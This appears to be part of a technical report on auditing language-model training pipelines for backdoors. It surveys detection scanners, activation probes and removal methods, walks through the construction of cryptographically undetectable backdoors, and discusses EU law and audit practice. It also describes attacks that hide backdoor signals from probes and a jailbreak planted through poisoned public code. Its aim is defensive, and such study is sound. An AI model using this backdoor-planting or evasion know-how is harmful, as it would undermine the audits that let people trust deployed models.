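- Detectors that did well in one image round often did poorly in the others, even though the task was the same.
- Weight classifiers worked best on small models and became much less effective as models grew.
- Clean models sometimes had "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. A model might associate cows with grass, for example, because most of its training pictures of cows showed them in fields. These shortcuts caused false alarms.

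TrojAI also planted most of its backdoors by training on poisoned data. Its detectors were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, so their scores may not carry over to backdoors that compromised code plants in some other way. TrojAI's final report calls the security of large language models an unsolved problem and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them.

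### Newer scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder with text because words can't change gradually as the colors in a patch can. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that avoids this problem by searching for the trigger in text the model generates. Backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples, so the scanner looks for strings that recur in the generated text. It then ranks them by how strongly they produce the unusual patterns that a trigger causes in the model's output and in its attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The scanner requires the model's weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behavior.

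*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* adds that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors like the ones in the test, a clean scan would therefore reduce the odds of a backdoor to about an eighth of what they were before the scan. The false-alarm rate is less certain because the test included only 13 clean models, which puts the 95% upper bound at 21%.

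The scanner mainly suits fixed triggers, such as a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step, free generation, on a model whose backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Because these methods rely on memorization, their usefulness in a pipeline audit may depend on how the pipeline was compromised. Compromised loss code that adds the same trigger to thousands of examples might cause a model to memorize the trigger, although these studies didn't test that. If someone edits the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to memorize.

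*ToxScreen* tried a list of candidate strings and ranked them by how often they produced the attacker's behavior, which recovered the trigger whenever the backdoor was effective. This method requires the auditor to have some idea of the behavior and a list that includes the trigger. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one. They produced strings that made the model break its safety rules but had nothing to do with the backdoor. This is a reason to be cautious about the alternative trigger words mentioned earlier, since a string that produces harmful output may show only that the model is easy to manipulate.

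Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to find. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from a known hidden behavior to a trigger such as "the year is 2028". They looked for changes to the model's internal state that would produce the behavior, then tried to interpret those changes. The method worked on simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

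Another approach is to train the suspect model to report its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to do this and reports that poisoned models learned to state their triggers precisely. The auditor needs to be able to train the model and should test any trigger it reports, since the answer could be wrong.

Researchers playing the part of code-level attackers have also trained models to pass known scanners.

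### Analyzing activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes an input. An auditor who can read them can build a linear probe, a simple test for a particular internal pattern. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation on inputs that set off the backdoor and $\mu_0$ the average on other inputs, the probe gives a new activation $h$ the score

$$s = (\mu_1 - \mu_0) \cdot h$$

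A high score means that the model's internal state resembles its state when the backdoor is active.

Reese and colleagues tested probes on 40 language models from TrojAI. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a median AUC of 0.993 and an average of 0.935. The signal was usually present by the fourth layer. Probes did best, with an AUC of 0.998, when the model had learned to produce the attacker's text immediately after the trigger. When the text could appear anywhere later, the average was 0.865.

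To build these probes, the researchers needed inputs containing the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites other probes that researchers built from generic pairs of contrasting text without the trigger. Those probes still detected when test models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. But a probe can detect a backdoor only while the model is processing the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for certifying one beforehand.

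Attackers can also weaken the signal that a backdoor leaves inside a model. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model behave as if marked text were absent. Output tests missed it unless the auditor knew the trigger. When models were trained to hide the backdoor better, probing every layer still revealed a faint signal in the first few layers, including in a model with 80 billion parameters.

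A more detailed method uses sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features that people can try to interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some features separated prompts with and without the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. In TrojAI, researchers trained autoencoders without using information about the backdoor and could not show that any feature corresponded to it.

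Searching for abnormal activations has a different weakness, because a backdoor can use the same parts of the model as normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that a language-switching backdoor worked through the parts that normally handle language. If other backdoors from pretraining work this way too, their activations may look ordinary.

### Comparing the model with a trusted one

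An auditor can also run the suspect model and a second model, trained with independently obtained code and software, on the same inputs and examine where their outputs differ. This method doesn't assume any particular kind of trigger, but it finds the backdoor only if the inputs include the trigger or something close to it.

Repeating an honest training run with the same data can also produce very different weights, as the replay experiments showed, so the auditor has to distinguish a backdoor from these ordinary differences. In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on activations ranked the one relevant text second of 512, between two meaningless strings of numbers, and an auditor would have had to recognize it as the clue.

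The comparison is easier if the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted one, since the auditor needs to examine only what fine-tuning changed. Without a trusted model, an auditor can train several smaller "student" models to imitate the suspect. Reese and colleagues report that students of a backdoored model differed from it in ways a statistical test could detect, and they call this one of the most successful methods when the auditor has little data.

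| Method | Access it needs | Backdoor it assumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | Ability to run the model | The test inputs contain the trigger | Rare triggers |
| Trigger search | Usually the weights; some methods also need to know the hidden behavior | Short, fixed trigger | Triggers based on meaning, and false alarms from natural trojans |
| Weight classifier | Weights, plus similar models known to be clean or backdoored | Resembles the backdoors in that collection | Large models and unfamiliar attacks |
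| Activation analysis | Activations, and usually example inputs | Leaves a recognizable internal pattern | Works mainly when the trigger is present |
| Comparison with a trusted model | Both models | The trusted pipeline doesn't share it | Ordinary differences between honest models |

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners might overcome these weaknesses, but the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues mentioned earlier rules out such scanners for some models unless a widely held assumption in cryptography is false.

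"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines a backdoor as two algorithms. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their application, such as a few different digits in the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

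The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $T$ gives nearly the same results on $\tilde{h}$ as on an honestly trained model $h$:

$$\big|P(T(\tilde{h}) = 1) - P(T(h) = 1)\big| \approx 0$$

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the weaker form of undetectability, called black-box, the test can only run the model, while in the stronger form, called white-box, it can also read the weights and the training data.

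Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model using a digital signature. The backdoored model checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which only the key holder can produce. An auditor who can only run the model can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but one who can examine its internals might notice the signature check.

Their white-box result covers models that use random Fourier features. Such a model computes

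$$\Phi(x) = \cos\big(2\pi(Gx + b)\big), \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(w \cdot \Phi(x)\big)$$

The numbers in $G$ and $b$ are random and never change. Training adjusts only $w$. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in $G$. They choose a secret key $k$ and draw each row $g$ of $G$ so that $g \cdot k$ is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 2.5. Otherwise, the rows look like ordinary random numbers.

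To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $k$ to the input. This adds a half-integer to the number multiplied by $2\pi$ inside each cosine, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1)$ is about 0.81, while $\cos(2\pi \times 2.6)$ is about −0.81. Since every feature changes sign, so does the weighted sum, and the model gives the opposite answer. This works for any trained weights $w$, and no separate code checks for a trigger.

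An auditor who knew the key could multiply it by each row of $G$ and see the results cluster around half-integers. Without the key, the auditor would have to find one hidden direction among a huge number. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell such rows from ordinary random ones. Telling them apart is a problem known as continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers consider it hard because an efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and much of modern cryptography relies on those problems being hard.

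The attack depends on controlling the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a verifier could supply them or require proof that the trainer sampled them correctly. The seed commitment in Proof-of-Training-Data would also give an attacker much less choice over them.

### A working implementation

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the backdoor using only NumPy and SciPy, two standard Python libraries (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, September 2026). Their main model had 64 input values and 1,200 random features. It was right on 68.8% of ordinary inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

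At first, adding the key changed the model's answer 86.9% of the time. The researchers traced the shortfall to a setting that let the products $g \cdot k$ stray too far from half-integers. After they tightened it, the key changed the answer up to 99.9% of the time. A random fake key changed the answer about half the time, as expected by chance.

They then ran six statistical tests, three on the random features and three on the model's behavior. None found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models. They also compared two clean models and again found no difference, which they treated as a check on the tests' sensitivity. But that comparison shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. Testing a model with a backdoor that the tests should catch would have been more informative.

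The experiment shows that someone with ordinary programming skills can build this backdoor, but not that the backdoor is secure against a determined auditor in a small model. The proof concerns what happens as models grow, and Collins and colleagues warn that the underlying problem may not be hard at the sizes they used, which were at most 128 input values. They also didn't test an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

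### What the proofs mean for language models

The white-box proof applies only to models with a layer of random numbers that training never changes. Developers normally train all of a large language model's layers, so the proof doesn't show that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary one. It also shows only that some backdoors are undetectable, and the scanners described above did find many simpler ones.

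*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a large class of deep feedforward networks. In its construction, backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. This backdoor has a different effect, letting the key holder find very different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output.

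*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) shows how to hide a signal in a trained model's weights, under a different assumption about which problems are hard. Its proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that also has random noise added, so an auditor who has the original weights could still see that someone changed them, even if the auditor couldn't tell whether the change was harmless.

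*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It proves that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned data can't create this kind of advantage. If a model can learn to recognize triggers from examples, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples can too. Experiments on language models supported this. The result probably also covers loss code that makes mislabeled copies in memory, since the model learns that backdoor from labels as well. It would not cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

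Kaneko's defender also starts with labeled examples of the trigger, so the result is more useful after someone has discovered an attack than in a routine audit. *ToxScreen* and TrojAI's probes also showed that auditors can often find the rest of a backdoor if they already know something about it, but often can't if they know nothing. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) adds a theoretical reason for this gap by showing that a defense can be possible in principle and still require an impractical amount of computation.

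### Reducing the risk without finding the backdoor

A developer can try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. In one method, selective amnesia, the developer retrains the model on clean data with random labels until it loses both its ability to perform its real task and any backdoor. The developer then restores that ability by training the model on a small set of correctly labeled examples.

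TrojAI scored such methods by fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{attack success before} - \text{attack success after}}{\text{attack success before}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}}$$

If a treatment cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity would be $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. On image models, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored at least 0.94. On language models, the best score on a leaderboard in their report was 0.52, and the backdoors still worked 66% of the time on average after that treatment. The score also overstates how well the method worked, because clean models in the test received full marks for the attack part of the formula.

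*Compositional Threat Analysis* cites better results on test models from targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well even when someone disturbs its activations. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how often it works before and after any treatment, so they can't confirm that the treatment worked. If the model was already clean, the treatment may reduce its accuracy without any benefit.

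Goldwasser and colleagues propose neutralizing backdoors while the model is in use. The developer runs the model on several copies of each input, adds different random noise to each copy, and combines the answers. If the noise is somewhat larger than the attacker's change, it masks the trigger. The developer needs to know roughly how large that change is, and an attacker who knows the defense can prepare a backdoor that withstands the noise. The method suits numerical inputs better than text, where a trigger may be an ordinary phrase. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) also studies how to remove backdoors without detecting them.

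Retraining from trusted parts is more reliable but much more expensive. The developer needs reviewed code, an independently built environment, audited data, a trusted starting checkpoint and random numbers that no single person chose. If the developer has used replay to find the first bad interval, they can restart from the checkpoint before it instead of from the beginning. Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data is cheaper, but backdoors often survive it.

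When retraining isn't possible, the developer can restrict what the model does. If a backdoor makes a coding agent fetch an attacker's script, the fetch will fail on a machine without internet access. A bank could require a second, independently built model or a person to confirm each loan. These limits work even if nobody finds the trigger, although they make the model less useful.

Logs of inputs can also help. Collins and colleagues point out that their attacker has to add the same key every time. Someone who compared many loan applications might notice the same odd adjustment in several otherwise unrelated ones, even though no efficient test of the model would reveal the backdoor.

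## Deciding what the combined evidence supports

Other people will rely on the conclusion an auditor draws from several checks. An auditor who adds up the passes can easily claim something that none of them supports. The lender in the example below and all its figures are invented.

### A lender with three good results

A lender in the European Union fine-tunes a published language model with 8 billion parameters. The model reads loan applications from individuals and predicts whether each applicant will repay. The lender has three pieces of evidence:

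- An outside auditor examined the fine-tuning dataset, which contains 40,000 past applications labeled by whether the borrower repaid. The auditor recorded the file's hash and found no sign of poisoning, using a filter that caught 46 of 50 poisoned examples planted in a copy.
- A lock file pins every Python library by hash.
- The finished model made the right prediction for 91% of 5,000 applications that the lender had kept out of training.

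Nobody recorded which version of the training code ran. An engineer started the job from a personal copy of the repository, in a month when the team changed the code 14 times.

The results concern a file, a list of approved libraries and a model's performance on ordinary applications. The lender has no record showing that the training job read the audited file or ran with the libraries on the list.

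Suppose someone altered the lender's own training script ($C_1$) instead of leaving it honest ($C_0$). If the three results are independent once the script is fixed, their combined likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{audit} \mid C_1)}{P(\text{audit} \mid C_0)} \times \frac{P(\text{lock file} \mid C_1)}{P(\text{lock file} \mid C_0)} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid C_1)}{P(\text{score} \mid C_0)} \approx 1$$

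The audit and the lock file each contribute a ratio of 1, because changing the training script affects neither. The test score contributes a ratio close to 1, because the backdoor in the film-review experiment lowered accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and a 91% score on 5,000 test cases has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. The three good results therefore give the lender almost no evidence about its training script.

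### What the lender may claim

The lender could write this:

> An independent auditor examined dataset D1 and found no sign of poisoning. The auditor's filter caught 46 of 50 poisoned examples planted in a copy of D1. Our lock file, L1, pins each Python library by hash. Model M1 was correct on 91% of 5,000 applications kept out of training. We have no record of the code that produced M1 or of the files the training job loaded. We therefore reach no conclusion about whether M1 learned only from D1 or about whether it contains a backdoor.

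In the real document, a full hash would follow each label. The lender may not write this:

> We trained the model only on independently audited data, using verified software, and it contains no backdoors.

The auditor examined a file, but "audited data" is a claim about what the model learned from. This mistake is the easiest to miss because the claim sounds like a summary of the audit. "Verified software" is a similar mistake, because a list of approved libraries doesn't show what ran. The lender couldn't justify "contains no backdoors" even with a perfect record of the code, since no available test can rule out every rare trigger.

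The acceptable version lists each object, the result of each check, the filter's catch rate and what is missing. Similarly, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one if they can't get enough evidence about something important.

### The cheapest way to close the gap

The lender should first spend an hour looking for an existing record of the Git hash. The cloud provider's job history, a saved container or an experiment-tracking tool may have stored it. A reviewer could then read that version of the code. This would only partly close the gap, because that version wouldn't include any edits the engineer hadn't committed.

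If there is no such record, the cheapest option is probably to train the model again. Once the lender stops using the old model, it doesn't have to find out what the old code did. For the new run, a reviewer reads the training script and tests its loss and gradient on a small batch. Someone outside the training team builds the environment on a clean machine, and a separate service starts the job and records its inputs.

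If the original job took six hours on eight processors, repeating it takes 48 processor-hours, or $144 at an assumed $3 an hour. The reviewer's time would cost much more. The reviewer can't replay the old run because the lender saved no intermediate checkpoints or random seeds.

The lender could then write a stronger conclusion:

> A service that the training team does not control started the run that produced model M2. The service recorded code version C2, dataset D1, container E2 and starting checkpoint S1 as the inputs. A reviewer who did not write C2 read all of it and found no unexplained change to the data, loss or updates. On a test batch, C2's loss and gradient matched those the reviewer had calculated separately. We did not examine how the supplier produced S1, and our tests cannot rule out a backdoor with a rare trigger.

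This closes the gap in the code record, but the published model that the lender started from is still unexamined. Retraining could cost far too much for a company that spent months pretraining a model. If it had kept the checkpoints, replaying selected intervals of the training run would probably be its cheapest way to get evidence.

### Whether data poisoning should come first

A lender with a small budget might ask whether the training code deserves this much attention. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned data the main threat, both in pretraining and in the later stages that turn a raw model into a product. They give other routes of attack lower priority because they think those are easier to detect.

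Banerjee and Aarne's argument is strongest for pretraining data, which an attacker can poison without any access to the developer. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator who, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 was later trained on that text, and by their account this let users bypass its safety guardrails. They also acknowledge that this kind of poisoning is unreliable, because an outsider can't control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

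The argument about detection is weaker. Its examples are pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, and noising, which changes weights at random. Pruning leaves obvious zeros, and noising makes the loss jump, which a developer would notice by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints.

Both of these changes damage the model, which an attacker planting a backdoor tries to avoid. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss code left accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos at 65.3%, the same as a clean model's. In the attack by Li and colleagues, the logged loss closely followed that of a clean run. A developer watching for a sudden jump in the loss would have missed both attacks. Even direct changes to weights can be subtle. Microsoft added a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons.

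Banerjee and Aarne don't discuss backdoors planted through the loss code. The only attacks on training infrastructure they mention are ones that slow down AI development with bugs and inefficiencies, which they call plausible but leave out of scope. Their ranking therefore provides no evidence that a code-level backdoor is easy to detect.

The point about access also supports only part of the ranking. According to Banerjee and Aarne, poisoning the data used after pretraining usually requires inside access, and someone with that access may be able to change the training code too. Attackers can also reach the pipeline from outside, as they did through LiteLLM and Lightning. Banerjee and Aarne's list of likely attackers includes nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI systems and terrorist groups, and only the terrorist groups are limited to poisoning public data. Nation-states, which they consider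 the most likely attackers, can recruit insiders and compromise suppliers.

Even if data poisoning is the likelier attack, it may not be the larger risk once an auditor has checked the data. Take the earlier example of a customer who starts with a 4% chance of poisoned data and a 1% chance of compromised code. If the audit catches a share $c$ of poisoned datasets, the two remaining risks are in the ratio

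$$4(1-c) : 1$$

Compromised code and poisoned data are equally likely when $c$, the share of poisoned datasets the audit catches, is 75%. If $c$ is 90%, compromised code is two and a half times as likely as poisoned data. If it is 50%, poisoned data is twice as likely. Against an attack like Phantom Transfer, which got nearly all its examples past a fully informed judge, $c$ could be close to zero. The customer therefore needs to know how well the audit works before deciding what to check next.

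### Swapped models and layered defenses

Banerjee and Aarne also worry about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one. A reviewer could check the data, the code and the whole training run without noticing, because the file in use did not come from that run. They propose signing checkpoints, verifying them at each stage, regularly comparing the hash of the model in use with the approved one, and requiring more than one person to authorize each deployment. They also warn that an attacker could swap the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, for one that contains a backdoor's trigger.

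These checks require few resources, and the lender should adopt them. They don't help much during training because the weights change at every update, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this and call for research into training runs that an auditor can repeat exactly.

They also recommend combining several defenses, because none is enough alone. They would secure the infrastructure, audit the data, test the model and limit what it can do once deployed. This is good advice whichever attack is most common, and many of the access controls that protect data can protect training code too. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first and whether audits should routinely include reviewing the training code and replaying runs.

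### Ordering the work by attacker

The best order depends on who might attack and what they can reach.

| Attacker | What they can reach | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger posting on public websites | Pretraining data | Provenance and filtering, with a measured catch rate |
| Data supplier | The examples it delivers | Who or what produced each example, and the labels |
| Someone who compromises a public package | The environment of everyone who installs it | Installed files against an independent build |
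| Employee, or someone using a stolen account | Training code, and often the data | The version that ran, its approvals and a replay |
| Supplier of the starting model | Starting weights and any code that comes with them | The supplier's records, an independent implementation of the code and tests of the weights |
| Someone with access to model storage | Finished weights | Hashes recorded when training ended |

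Banerjee and Aarne leave out criminals who want money because they expect backdooring a leading AI company's model to be less profitable than ransomware or theft. That assumption doesn't fit the lender, because a backdoor that gets fraudulent applications approved would earn the attacker money directly.

Such a criminal could try to poison the data by submitting applications that contain a trigger phrase. But the labels record whether each borrower repaid, so the criminal would have to take out the loans and pay them back. If the attack needed 250 examples, as in the gibberish experiment, the criminal would have to repay 250 loans. Bribing an engineer or stealing an account could be much cheaper. The lender should therefore start by auditing its code, accounts and packages. A company that pretrains on the open web and already controls its code tightly has better reason to start with the data.

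The attacker's resources matter too. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of protection, adapted from a framework by the research organization RAND:

- The lowest is for attackers with about ten experienced people and up to $1 million.
- The middle level is for operations with about 100 people, a year to work and up to $10 million.
- The highest is for states that can assign 1,000 people for several years and spend close to $1 billion.

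The lender could reasonably plan for the lowest level, where second approvals, pinned packages and recorded runs would stop many attacks. Replaying runs on different hardware makes more sense for a developer that expects attacks at the two higher levels.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act imposes separate duties for data and for cybersecurity. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

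The data duty is in Article 10, which covers "training, validation and testing data sets" in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. A provider (the company responsible for the system) must manage how it collects, labels and cleans the data, and check for bias and gaps. The data must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Article 10 doesn't mention training code, libraries or the training run, so the lender could meet this duty with the evidence it already has about its data.

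Article 15 is broader. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says that systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and against attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". A recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that providers should take account of the underlying computing infrastructure.

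A compromised library would probably fall under the general duty, since someone outside the company would be using it to change the model's outputs. An employee who misuses legitimate access is a less certain case, because that person may not be an "unauthorised third party". Article 15 doesn't mention training code or records of the training run, so a provider could argue that a general description of its security is enough.

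Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, sets start dates of December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the amendment's publication date as July 24, 2026. In general, a system already in use when the rules start will be covered only if its design changes significantly after that. If the lender deploys its model before December 2027 and makes no such change, these duties may never apply to it.

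Under the amendments, a system will also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and meets certain conditions in that law.

### Who gets to see the code

The required paperwork has the same gap. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what a provider must document, including software versions, "the methods and steps performed for the development of the AI system", signed test reports and cybersecurity measures. It does not specifically require the version of the training code that ran, logs of the run or saved checkpoints. The lender might satisfy the annex by accurately describing how it normally trains models.

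Regulators also get access to data more easily than to code. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, they receive full access to the documentation and datasets they need. They can see source code only if they make a reasoned request, they need the code to assess compliance, and checks based on the data and documentation "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". For the lender, the regulator would normally be the national financial supervisor.

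That order makes sense for protecting trade secrets, but it puts the code last even when the code is what the regulator doubts. In that case, the regulator could argue that data checks are insufficient from the start, because a clean dataset is equally likely whether or not the code is malicious. It is unclear whether courts would accept this argument, or whether the "source code of the high-risk AI system" includes the code used to train it.

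According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in every listed area except biometrics assess themselves, with no outside assessor required. Credit scoring is one of those areas, so the lender would assess its own pipeline.

Some systems do need an outside assessor. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives that assessor full access to the datasets where relevant, but allows access to the trained model only after all other reasonable means have failed. If the data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the model before applying again. The annex has no equivalent rule for compromised training code. The assessor can demand more evidence and visit the premises where the system is developed, so a determined assessor could examine the pipeline.

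### NIST guidance and ISO/IEC 42001

The closest match to a pipeline audit is SP 800-218A, guidance published in July 2024 by the US standards agency NIST. It adapts general advice on secure software development to generative AI and other large general-purpose models. It recommends checking data for poisoning and tampering before use, protecting and reviewing the code, and tracking the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to build a model.

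NIST's guidance covers the training code and the environment and recommends documenting the training process, but it does not require a developer to prove that the recorded inputs produced the finished weights. The guidance is also voluntary, so a customer who wants this evidence has to require it in a contract.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work. Outside auditors can certify an organization against it. Its controls cover the origin, quality and preparation of data, and the documentation of design, development, tools and computing resources. The organization must keep event logs at least while the AI system is in use, but it can choose whether to log training. A certificate shows that the organization has a working management system, but it isn't a finding about any particular model.

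| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training code | Environment | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not named, but the general duty may cover it | Names pre-trained components; the general duty may cover the rest | No specific record required |
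| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary | Protection and review | Tracking of libraries, frameworks and pipelines | Documentation, but no replay or proof |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | General development records | Records of tools and computing resources | Logs required only while the system is in use |

Lawmakers would struggle to require proof of an entire large training run, because nobody can yet produce it. Reuel and colleagues list verifiable audits among the field's open problems. But requiring developers to record the code version, the container and the files each job loaded would need no new research.

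### Writing the audit contract

A contract for a dataset audit should name the dataset by hash and state that the auditor will not examine the code, environment, training run or finished model. The title also matters, because customers will take "Audit of dataset D1" and "Audit of our loan model" to mean different things, even if the work is the same.

A pipeline auditor needs read access to the repository's full history, the settings, the container, the job records and the saved checkpoints, as well as permission to run the code on a separate machine. A customer who buys a finished model should negotiate this access before signing, because the supplier has little reason to grant it later.

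The amended EU Act will help with some suppliers, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. However, this doesn't apply to suppliers of free and open-source tools, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The maintainers of a package like LiteLLM wouldn't have to make such an agreement with the lender for the free version, so the lender would have to inspect or rebuild it.

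### Keeping records

For every run, the developer should keep the code version, settings, random seeds, container, list of loaded files, batch records and final hash. These take up little space compared with checkpoints. A full checkpoint of the lender's model is 96 gigabytes, so twenty come to 1.9 terabytes and cost about $38 a month to store, at an assumed two cents per gigabyte.

The lender can easily keep all 20 checkpoints for as long as it uses the model. A developer of a much larger model may have to choose which to keep. It should keep at least the starting and final checkpoints, plus enough from the rest of the run for a verifier to pick intervals at random. It should also keep them for some time after retiring the model, since a customer may only discover a problem then.

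### Separating the builder from the verifier

The people who check a run need a separate reporting line as well as separate accounts, machines and software. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A verifier who reports to the executive in charge of the model isn't independent, even when working on separate computers. The lender's verifier could report to the board's audit committee instead.

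The lender should also test whether its verifiers can find an attack. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which specialists attack a replica of a company's training system. The attackers begin with full access and knowledge of the defenses, then get less of both in later rounds. The results would show how much protection the company needs to stop them.

A lender could run a smaller version by asking an outside specialist to plant a harmless backdoor in some copies of the training code and leave others clean. If the verifiers find six of ten backdoors and raise no false alarms, the lender can report that result in its conclusion, as it did with the data filter's catch rate.

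### Repeating checks after a change

An assurance conclusion applies only to the versions listed in it. When the lender updates a library and trains model M3, its conclusion about M2 is still valid but doesn't cover M3. The lender needs to check the changed library and test M3's finished weights, but it can reuse the dataset audit if the dataset's hash is the same.

The EU AI Act requires a new assessment only after a "substantial modification". That threshold is too high for detecting a compromised pipeline, since a few added lines of loss code can plant a backdoor. Any change to a recorded hash should trigger a check, though the check can be short if the change is small.

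The trigger should be automatic, because people may not know that something has changed. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of software development with AI agents, warns that these agents can change dependencies, run code in build environments and make changes that bypass human review. The survey defines five levels of autonomy above simple autocomplete, and at the fourth, a person approves only the finished result. If an agent updates a library while fixing an unrelated bug, the engineer who approves the fix may not notice the update. A launch service that runs only approved versions would hold the job until someone had reviewed the change.
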